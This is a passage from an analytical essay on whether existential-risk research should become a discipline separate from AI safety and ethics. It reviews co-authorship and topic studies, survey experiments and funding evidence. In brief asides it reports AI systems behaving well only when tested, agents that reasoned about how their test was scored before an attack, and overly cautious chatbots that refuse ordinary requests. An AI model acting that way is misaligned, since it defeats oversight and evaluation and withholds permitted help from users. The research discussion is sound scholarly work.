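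The 51% figure also needs caution, because one keyword from the other list is enough to classify an author as mixed, and some of the keywords are very general. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness researcher who validates a new measure may be counted as mixed. In a trial on papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords wrongly flagged 41% of irrelevant papers as safety and 56% as ethics. They added the language model to remove such papers, but still used the keywords to assign each remaining paper to a field. Authors with many papers also had more chances to match a stray keyword.

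The share of researchers who really work on both sides is therefore probably below 51%, but it is unlikely to be tiny. Only 9.5% of the papers matched words from both lists, so many of the mixed authors must have written some papers that matched only safety words and others that matched only ethics words.

### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between safety and ethics is fragile and depends on a small number of people. They report in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of bridging connections, although their detailed results concern authors rather than papers. They looked at the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains.

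This is less alarming when compared with the study's control. Roytburg and Miller kept every link in place but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random among the authors. In the shuffled network, the best-connected 5% still appeared on 86.4% of the chains between the two groups. The difference from the real network is statistically significant but small. A few prolific authors connect people throughout the network, regardless of those people's labels, and losing them would also cut many safety researchers off from each other.

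The chain lengths show a similar pattern. A chain of five links or fewer joined 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with about 21.5% expected with shuffled labels, so the two fields are farther apart than they would be by chance. But the ethics authors are themselves scattered. Such a chain joined only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, who look like a fairly dense community. An ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five links of a randomly chosen safety author than of another randomly chosen ethics author.

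Co-authorship is also a strict test of whether two fields are connected. Researchers can read each other's work, borrow a method or sit on the same review panel without writing a paper together. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this limit and say they measured social and institutional separation, which leaves open how far ideas spread between the fields.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

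In a 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers to look for exchanges of ideas between the two fields. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions. A paper that never mentions the other field gets 1, one that cites it in passing gets 2, and one that makes the other field's positions its central topic gets 4. The integration score measures how far a paper combines the concerns or methods of both fields.

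A paper with two low scores (1 or 2) falls under "disengagement", as did 95.4% of the papers whose text was available. Of the remaining 163 papers, 32 discuss the other field only to reject its approach, 72 combine the two fields' concerns without much discussion of the other's positions, and 59 both combine the concerns and discuss the other's positions, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "critical bridging".

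The paper describes disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between safety and ethics, but neither of its scores measures refusal. A team that finds a better way to detect mislabelled images has no reason to mention discrimination law, and its paper will get the lowest score on both scales. Most papers on heart valves presumably don't discuss cancer either, which doesn't show that cardiologists are hostile to oncologists. Judging whether 95.4% is high would require the same figure for two neighbouring fields on good terms, such as computer vision and language processing.

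About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers rejected the other field's approach outright. One ethics paper called worries about loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns". The imbalance fits Häggström's impression that the calls for silence came mostly from AI ethics, but both numbers are small, and the bitterness of 2023 rarely appears in formal research papers. It may be easier to find on social media and web forums, which the study did not cover.

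Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study probably makes the fields look further apart than they are, because all of its ethics papers come from the two specialist conferences, FAccT and AIES. Silva and Oduro found that about two-thirds of ethics papers appear at the big conferences on machine learning and language processing. At two of the biggest, NeurIPS and ICML, nearly half of the ethics papers are about privacy, which is a more technical subject than the governance and public participation work common at FAccT and AIES. The 2026 study therefore leaves out much of the ethics research closest in method to technical safety work.

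The scores are also in some doubt. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including every paper that the model had first put in one of the three small groups. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations and changed their scores where the explanations persuaded them, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because the human judgments were no longer independent of the model's.

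Only 100 of the checked papers came from the disengaged group, which contains more than 3,300 papers. If the model misclassified just 2% of that group, about 67 papers would belong in the three small groups instead, and moving them would enlarge those groups by about two-fifths. This would hardly change the conclusion that most papers ignore the other field, but it could easily change a comparison between the small groups.

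Papers that discuss the other field are more likely to deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values an AI system should follow. About three in ten of both the bridging and the hostile papers do, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with making systems robust against attack, but none of the bridging or hostile papers do.

This pattern is a little surprising, because the fields share technical problems. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, how systems cope with unfamiliar data and how far to trust benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a paper from each field on whether tests measure what they are supposed to measure. The ethics paper criticizes many benchmarks for lacking a definition of what they measure. The safety paper warns that a tool for detecting whether a model represents a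 sentence as true may really be detecting the word "not".

### The growth of safety research

AI safety was a very small subject at the main conferences until recently. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. Ethics research grew about as fast as the conferences and stayed between 5% and 7% of papers. Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025.

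The growth took place almost entirely outside the specialist ethics conferences. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at FAccT, AIES or EAAMO, a smaller conference on access and equity. The two communities often meet at the general conferences, because ethics researchers go to those too, but safety researchers rarely go to the ethics conferences.

Safety and ethics papers also rely on different evidence. About 94% of safety papers use automatic measurements, such as benchmark scores, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 10% of ethics papers include a study of people, and about 5% examine a system in use. For safety papers, both figures are around 1%. A researcher trained in one field might therefore have trouble judging work from the other, even work on a harm that both fields study.

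The gap between the 11% of safety papers and the 78% of ethics papers that mention harm to people or social groups also depends partly on Silva and Oduro's instructions to the language model. They told it not to count catastrophic risk on its own as social harm. A safety paper whose abstract mentioned no harm except the risk that AI could kill everyone would not be part of the 11%.

Their evidence about race depends less on such choices. They found 254 papers with a serious focus on race and separately checked which vocabulary each abstract used for the harm. It was the vocabulary of ethics in 245 abstracts, and only three abstracts included the vocabulary of safety. Several of the papers found that methods for removing toxic language from AI systems had harmed speakers of African American English. Developers would normally call such methods safety measures, but the researchers who studied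 the harm described it as an ethics problem. This is good evidence that the two fields divide up subjects as well as people, even when that leaves the side effects of a safety method to the ethics field.

### Existential risk in the conference papers

Silva and Oduro found only 28 safety papers on the most alarming subjects, which is surprising given the field's public warnings. Of these, 14 are about scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities, two about control and one about biological risk.

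That count leaves out other subjects closely tied to existential risk. The same table lists 113 papers on scalable oversight and 37 on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act. Adding these brings the count to 178 papers, about 8% of the total. The share of safety papers connected with existential risk could be 1%, 8% or far more, depending on whether one counts the most alarming topics, the topics existential-risk researchers developed, or every paper written out of fear of catastrophe.

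Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of the safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. These percentages imply about six papers in the first year and eight in the last, so the share fell because other safety research grew. Research on attacking, testing and restraining language models rose from 18% to 60% of safety papers over the same period, as chatbots came into wide use. The newcomers to conference safety research mostly work on systems that people can already use, though they may also fear later ones.

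### The community outside the conferences

Low numbers at conferences could also mean that existential-risk researchers publish elsewhere. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and company reports. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, because they wanted only peer-reviewed work and didn't want to count the same paper twice. These are sensible reasons, but much safety research appears first or only in the kinds of publications these studies left out. None of the four studies covers posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

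Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. The fullest history of that ecosystem is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues. It traces the community to effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself, three ideas that brought several earlier groups together.

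Ahmed and her colleagues write that the community passed on these ideas through career advice and research papers, as well as forums, forecasts and prize competitions. Silva and Oduro, who draw on the same research, add that its members have overlapping networks of funders. A student could therefore come across the subject on a forum, get advice on entering it, win a prize for a first piece of work and find a grant without submitting anything to a conference.

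According to a notice from Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy (CITP), where Ahmed presented the research, members of the community work throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations. They are not isolated in the ordinary sense, since they have the same employers as people outside the community, but they share readers and funders with each other.

Ahmed and her colleagues say that their ethnography did not explore parallel communities in depth, so it can't show whether AI ethics has equally tight networks. It also describes the AI safety community as it was before most of the growth in conference papers. People who joined in 2024 by writing a paper on chatbot attacks may never have read the forums or heard of the prizes.

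### Which boundary the studies measure

The four quantitative studies provide a good deal of evidence about the boundary between safety and ethics, but very little about the boundary a separate discipline would create, between existential risk and everything else. These boundaries differ because a large part of safety research is about ordinary failures of present systems.

In Roytburg and Miller's network, a researcher who studies human extinction and one who makes image classifiers more reliable on bad data can both count as safety authors. Any collaboration between them is a link within safety, so the 83.1% homophily figure doesn't show how often these two kinds of researcher work together. Advocates of a separate discipline therefore can't use it to argue that existential-risk research has already left the rest of AI safety, and opponents can't use it to show what would happen if it did.

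Even the open discussion between the fields is mostly about topics other than existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to list the topics of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own. Only about 20 dealt with catastrophic and existential risk as such. Far more dealt with how to evaluate AI systems or with the limits of technical safeguards.

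Researchers could use existing methods to test the boundary between existential risk research and the rest of AI safety. Roytburg and Miller group their safety keywords under eight headings, including catastrophic and existential outcomes. Researchers could separate safety authors who use the keywords under that heading from those who don't, then measure homophily between the two groups. However, keywords show only what a paper is about. An interpretability researcher who fears extinction and is active on the forums, but whose papers don't mention existential risk, would be grouped with people who have never considered it. Classifying that person correctly would require asking researchers why they do their work, whose work they read and who funds them.

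## Arguments for a separate discipline

People want to separate existential-risk research from other work on AI's harms for opposite reasons. Some existential-risk researchers think that other work under the same name distorts their research or takes its funding. Some critics of that research think it has taken over the word "safety" and draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Most of these reasons, however, would justify something smaller than a new discipline.

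### The size of the stakes

One argument begins with how bad extinction would be:

1. Human extinction would be far worse than any harm AI causes today, since it would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations.
2. The chance that AI will cause it is large enough to matter.
3. Work on a disaster that is both enormous and reasonably likely should take priority over work on smaller harms.
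4. Researchers in a field that covers every harm from AI will tend to favour the harms they can already count.
5. Work on existential risk therefore needs its own priorities, and a field of its own in which to set them.

On the second premise, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to an outcome such as human extinction. In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%. These numbers are informed guesses.

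Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, compare the argument to Pascal's wager. In the version they describe, people should believe in God because the penalty for disbelief is eternal damnation, however unlikely it is that God exists. An infinite penalty multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the conclusion is the same no matter how weak the evidence is.

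But the argument from stakes does not depend on infinite stakes. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), even without counting future generations. A one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to 8 million, and a one-in-a-billion chance to eight. The comparison with Pascal is therefore a good objection to giving extinction priority at almost any probability, but to answer people who believe the 5% figure, a critic has to show that it is too high.

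Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive. They say it could do without people only if mining, shipping and manufacturing were all fully automatic, and that each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene. This is a reasonable argument against sudden extinction, but it is weaker against other existential risks. A system that still needed human workers could keep people alive and permanently take away their control over their future.

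*Big bang, low bar* disputes *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. The title refers to a rule of risk assessment: the larger a possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention. That rule is a good reason to fund research on existential risk, but it has no bearing on whether that research should be a separate discipline.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one, because broad fields do make room for rare disasters. Richards and colleagues mention asteroid strikes as a danger on which governments sensibly spend little, but astronomy still has specialists who look for dangerous asteroids. The argument from stakes supports a subfield with its own budget. To justify a new discipline, the argument's defenders would have to show that funders and reviewers in a broad field can't apply different priorities to different problems.

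### Alignment and what chatbots refuse to do

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on alignment. In 2022 he argued that people shouldn't judge alignment research by companies' decisions to make their chatbots inoffensive.

Alignment, in his sense, means getting a system to try to do what its designers want, whatever that is. One company could use an alignment technique to stop its chatbot from discussing elections, and a competitor could use the same technique to make its chatbot discuss them. If companies present extremely cautious chatbots as the great successes of alignment, users who find them irritating may turn against alignment. That would be dangerous, because people may need the same research to prevent a catastrophe.

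A reader replied that this was already happening. Stability AI had delayed version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it on data without sexual images, and the new version seemed worse at drawing people. The reader knew of somebody who had bought an expensive machine to train an uncensored alternative.

Another reader argued that if only a few large companies can afford to build advanced AI, solving alignment could give them or their governments unprecedented power. Christiano expected competition to keep the companies' profits reasonable. He suggested that people who dislike the effects of AI should oppose particular uses of it, or AI development altogether, instead of hoping that nobody can control it. His point about profits doesn't apply to a government that uses obedient AI to make itself impossible to remove, which would also be an existential catastrophe. The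 value of alignment research therefore depends partly on who decides what the systems are used for.

Christiano distinguishes a technique from the decisions people make with it. Either can cause large or small harms. He wrote that existing systems are already misaligned, in that they often do things their designers didn't want, and that applying alignment techniques to them helps ground the research in experiments. One reader found his title misleading because it suggested a split between long-term and near-term safety that he wasn't proposing. His argument supports using the word "alignment" more clearly but gives no reason to create a new discipline.

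### Being open about the goal

Christiano gave a better reason for separation in a comment on Casper's post about near-term applications. He agreed with much of the post and thought some of those applications might deserve to be top priorities. But he wanted readers to know what his own research was for, because he thought that clear goals make for better research and that he might otherwise mislead people.

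His example was mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks a model's internals for signs that it produced an ordinary-looking output for an unusual reason. ARC was mainly worried about two kinds of failure. A system might represent the world so differently from people that it answers questions with what a person would say instead of what is true. Or it might recognise a test, behave well, and act differently once it believes it is free to.

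Christiano thought self-driving cars were unlikely to have the first problem, since engineers can check a car's picture of the road against the road itself. He also thought cars had far more pressing problems than either of these. A reviewer who mistook ARC's project for car-safety research would reasonably ask why the team was doing theory instead of finding out which failures matter most on the road. If the team tried to satisfy that reviewer, its research on the original problem would get worse. Somebody might also support the project in the hope of safer cars, and Christiano would feel that ARC had won that support slightly dishonestly.

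Casper doubted that the two purposes differed so much, because he expected a tool that finds hidden faults in one kind of system to find them in others. Another reader suggested an exception, saying that a tool for detecting whether a model's output reflects the information it has would be of little use for a self-driving car whose mistakes come from limited ability. Casper accepted that improving a method in general is different from refining it for one application. Christiano accepted that work on adversarial evaluation, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model fail, could plausibly serve both purposes.

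The gap has since narrowed for one of ARC's two problems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had reasoned about how their test was scored, so a team that studies how models respond to tests can now justify its work by pointing to present failures as well as future ones. The other problem, a system that understands more than its supervisors do, still mostly concerns systems that nobody has built.

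The argument is convincing, but it justifies only modest changes. Researchers can state their goal in the first paragraph of a paper, whatever their field is called. Some theoretical work also needs reviewers who understand why the authors have ignored more urgent problems, which is a reason for a subfield with its own reviewers.

### Easier work under the same name

Yudkowsky wants one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure banks use AI to lend fairly. He told Albergotti for *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024) that the two risks are different and that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit long concerned with existential risk, also asked for more precision, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

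These remarks reflect a worry about money and recruits. Problems that researchers can study in present systems tend to produce results sooner than problems about systems that don't exist yet, and companies will pay to solve them because the solutions improve products. If both kinds of work count as "AI safety", a young researcher has every incentive to choose the easier kind, and a funder can spend its whole safety budget without funding any of the harder kind. A separate name and budget would protect the harder work.

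The growth of conference research on safety is partial evidence for a separate discipline. Agent foundations, one of the more theoretical topics, shrank to a tiny share of safety papers between 2020 and 2025. But the number of agent foundations papers hardly changed, so the growth in other topics didn't displace existing work. The researchers who joined those topics might otherwise have worked on agent foundations, or they might never have entered AI safety without a practical problem to work on. Publication counts can't distinguish between these possibilities.

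Crowding out also requires a fixed budget. Money that a company spends on making its chatbot polite would probably not have gone to the theory of superintelligent agents, whatever the two subjects were called. But a foundation with $10 million a year for "AI safety" has less for the hard problem each time it funds an easier one. It can solve this by reserving part of the money for the hard problem.

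Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people in the field of AI bias scorn extinction risk, and guessed that they broaden every term for work against extinction to kill that work. The history of the name suggests a less hostile explanation, since people worried about existential risk themselves helped broaden "AI safety" when they wanted respectability.

Others in the industry worry about politics more than money. One person who attended a March 2024 panel of the committee that advises the White House on AI told Albergotti that a broad definition of AI safety mixes political subjects, such as content moderation, with non-political ones, such as bioweapons. The term could then come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagreed. She said there was some support in both parties for addressing several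 present harms, including fraud against older people, damage to young people's mental health and surveillance of workers.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a similar fear among people in AI safety that, if they took up ordinary concerns, the resulting laws might leave out existential risk altogether. The article suggests that the opposite could happen, because voters anxious about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may become interested in how people could lose control of AI.

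Present harms can make existential risk look partisan or help it get a hearing, depending on the harm and the audience. None of this requires a new discipline. A foundation could earmark a budget for existential risk to keep other work from crowding it out, and a precise label would reduce political confusion, at least until people began using that label loosely too.

### Independent lines of inquiry

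Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics, but they concede that keeping the communities apart can have advantages. Separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis might dilute. Researchers who ignore the other side may also avoid divisive arguments about values, protect their funding from political polarisation and concentrate on concrete results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose collaborating only on shared research problems, and leave open whether uniting the communities or their moral outlooks would be feasible or desirable.

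Someone who wants a separate discipline can build on this concession:

1. Nobody yet knows which assumptions about the risks of AI are correct.
2. Researchers who depend on the same reviewers and funders tend to adopt the same assumptions, and so make the same mistakes.
3. Researchers in separate disciplines have different reviewers and funders, so they are more likely to make different mistakes.
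4. Keeping existential-risk research separate therefore makes it less likely that everyone will overlook the same danger.

Independence is valuable because it makes two teams less likely to miss the same flaw. Suppose two teams examine an AI system and each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that both miss it is 9% if their errors are independent, but 30% if they share all their assumptions and always miss the same flaws.

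Independent teams can check each other's work only if they look for the same flaws. A discipline of existential risk would study the largest harms and leave the rest to AI safety, so its members would not be checking AI safety's work. Independence is most useful when rival groups study the same question, such as whether a model is withholding information, and compare their answers.

A separate discipline could also contain less variety than a broad field. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) warn about "ideological sorting", in which people's opinions settle into opposed groups. With less sorting, more people hold unexpected combinations of views and can explain one group to the other, and echo chambers are less likely to form. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that isolated groups of researchers tend to reinvent each other's ideas and miss problems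 that lie between two fields.

The argument that shared reviewers and funders lead to shared mistakes comes closest to supporting a new discipline, because a new label alone would not give the field its own reviewers and funders. But several funders with different outlooks, or a subfield with its own review panels, would provide the same independence. A new discipline would not provide it if one or two donors paid for everything.

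### Who may speak for "safety"

Some critics of existential-risk research want to separate it from AI safety to stop its researchers from speaking for everyone who works on harm from AI. They argue that existential-risk researchers rely heavily on forecasts and on arguments about systems that don't exist, while researchers on present harms can document what has happened to particular people. They add that existential-risk researchers tend to hold contested moral views. When a government asks "AI safety" experts for advice, it may mistake one community's evidence and values for those of the whole subject. These critics therefore want existential-risk research to go by a name that doesn't imply that it represents the whole subject.

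Bristow and colleagues describe how AI alignment and AI ethics researchers differ in evidence and values, but warn that these two sides are partly stereotypes. The two sides probably disagree most about how likely people are to lose control of autonomous AI. Alignment researchers expect this to become possible if the technology keeps advancing, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. In their values, alignment researchers lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers towards helping those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Both sides think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

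Such differences don't usually split a field. Climate science includes people who measure past temperatures and people who model the next century, and economists have never agreed on how much to value equality. But because standards of evidence differ, an adviser should tell a minister whether the claim that "AI could do this" is based on an experiment or a thought experiment.

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, propose something close to the opposite of a split, though they are sometimes listed among its supporters. They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. They judged the field's technical agenda inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. In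 *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar's research group describes the article as a case for more sociotechnical work on AI safety.

Lazar also helped to organise a meeting of the two communities in November 2023. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports that the meeting brought together safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency. Lazar and Nelson's argument therefore supports a broader field, in which no single community decides what "safety" means.

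Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more hostile case in a 2024 paper. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, states the paper's thesis on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. It traces much of the motivation for building AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and says that people in the movement use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

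According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres support this history with the ancestry of the ideas, overlaps in membership, a shared interest in IQ, and discriminatory statements by leading figures. They also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. To test whether a product is safe, engineers have to know what it is for. A system that is supposed to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. Gebru and Torres conclude that building such systems is inherently unsafe, even when the companies doing it call themselves AI safety organisations.

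The engineering argument is the better of the two. A disreputable origin doesn't make a claim false, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the acronym is informative. Bristow and colleagues report the reply that the label conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people involved believe. That reply doesn't address the point about testing. But the engineering argument is still a weak reason for separate disciplines, because a rule against building general systems without a defined use would also reduce existential risk. Both communities therefore have a reason to oppose the AGI companies.

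The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who campaign against existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and has called them powerful latecomers who overlook years of work by AI's critics. If she is right, "schism" is misleading because the two groups were never one, and their separate origins support her on that. Her charge of lateness fits the company executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction better than it fits Yudkowsky, who was writing about the subject in 2001.

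These critics can reasonably ask for a clearer label. If existential-risk researchers called their work "AI existential safety" when they advised governments, officials would be less likely to mistake them for spokespeople on every harm from AI. Yudkowsky should also be content with this, though he wants separate names for opposite reasons.

### The distraction argument

The last argument is that existential risk takes attention and resources from present harms, so the two should have separate names and budgets. Richards and colleagues describe how this could happen. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can't study every risk, and money for one problem isn't available for another. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a vivid danger can dominate public discussion.

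They add that a rule aimed at superintelligence may interfere with other goals. For example, a ban on publishing AI models openly could make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate risks.

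Limited resources don't by themselves prove the argument. Money for existential risk might come from causes unrelated to AI, and interest in one danger of a technology might increase interest in the others. Whether talk of extinction distracts people is an empirical question, which researchers have at least partly tested.

### Three survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The February experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the May experiment had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the June experiment had 4,800 in the United States. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

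One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and what their impact would be if they happened.

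The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
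|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, some would appear to be confirmed by chance, so they also report p-values adjusted for this. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the only clear effect on worry about immediate harms was an increase in the first study.

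The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly misses the threshold. The third study was larger, and its results did not show a similar fall. Its published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a slight fall but not one as large as 0.42. The difference between the studies could be due to chance, the British participants or the questionnaire, since people in the second study rated one statement of each type and those in the third rated them all.

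Participants in the third study rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. This is odd if they were picturing human extinction. Perhaps they weren't, or perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room to rate extinction above serious harms such as job losses and misinformation.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. People read five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards, which is a poor approximation of months of news coverage. They could also give every danger a high rating, whereas a finance minister has to choose which to fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large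 Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Attention, money and laws after 2023

Grunewald's 2023 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum covers some of these institutional questions. He examined how attention to present harms changed after existential risk became a major news story that spring, using evidence on policy, internet searches, social media, grants and the history of environmentalism. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the existential-risk side.

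Grunewald used a statistical model to try to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally in the search data. Of 14 topics, people and organisations, only Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, clearly gained from interest in existential risk. Copyright and the search term "AI ethics" lost, though the loss for "AI ethics" was small. The estimated effects on the other ten were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no hidden factor affected both kinds of interest, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic. On Twitter, prominent critics of AI gained followers faster during the wave of extinction coverage than before it.

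His funding figures cover grants by the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations that work on present harms. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Ford's grants to Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year between the same dates. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period.

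These organisations were evidently not losing their funders, but the figures can't show whether they would have received more without the talk of extinction. Foundations may also take longer than a few months to change their plans. And the figures include no grants for existential-risk research, so they don't show how money was divided between the two sides.

They also stop in 2023. Public money for a subject close to existential risk has come since then, such as the £15 million alignment fund that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The fund's size doesn't show whether the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias or privacy. A proper test would sort the same funders' grants by purpose through 2025 and 2026 and check whether grants for present harms fell as grants for existential risk rose. Funders who never took up existential risk would serve as a comparison.

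The evidence on lawmakers is also mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses alongside other risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy, though introducing a bill takes much less of a legislature's time than passing one. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counts this as some evidence of crowding out, though the organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to address present harms.

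Researchers could measure competition for legislators' time by counting hours of committee hearings, or by comparing the subjects a bill covered before and after negotiation. The worries that Transformer describes show that both sides fear being crowded out, so a study should look for losses to either side.

Talk of extinction may also hold the public's attention less well than its critics assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it has not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. They contrast this with evidence that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and report testing such messages with 1,063 people. They want to mobilise the public for AI governance, so they have a practical interest in which messages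 work.

If concern about existential risk does distract from present harms, it is most likely to do so where somebody divides a fixed amount of money or time. Separate budget lines would protect work on present harms there, and both kinds of research could stay in the same field. A separate discipline would do little about the vivid headlines that started the argument, because newspaper editors don't choose stories based on how researchers organise their field.

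## What a separate discipline would cost

A separate discipline would give existential-risk researchers their own reviewers and budget but weaken their ties to people who study other harms from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI would do more harm as a result. They base this argument on purpose B, the requirement that a concept of AI safety should help to reduce harm.

### Two ways to rank research

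Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary versions of the AI safety research community. In the "Safe Scenario", researchers rank projects by how much they expect each one to reduce harm from AI, and politicians consult experts according to how much they know about reducing it. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", only catastrophic harm from future systems counts in either decision. In outline, the argument is:

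1. The concept of AI safety affects how much harm AI does, because it influences which research gets priority and whose advice shapes policy.
2. In the Safe Scenario, both decisions depend only on what would reduce harm.
3. In the Catastrophic Scenario, projects on present or smaller harms automatically get low priority, and experts on those harms have no say, however much good they could do.
4. A community that passes over some of the best ways to reduce harm will probably reduce it less.
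5. The Safe Scenario is therefore likely to be safer.

They apply the same reasoning to a third community, which accepts only engineering methods. They conclude that any other way of choosing projects and experts would probably do worse than the Safe Scenario.

The Safe Scenario has the better outcome largely because its community is assumed to always choose the projects that reduce harm most. Such a community can't do worse than one that follows another rule. But researchers who adopt a broad definition of AI safety still have to estimate how much harm each project would prevent, and their estimates may be biased.

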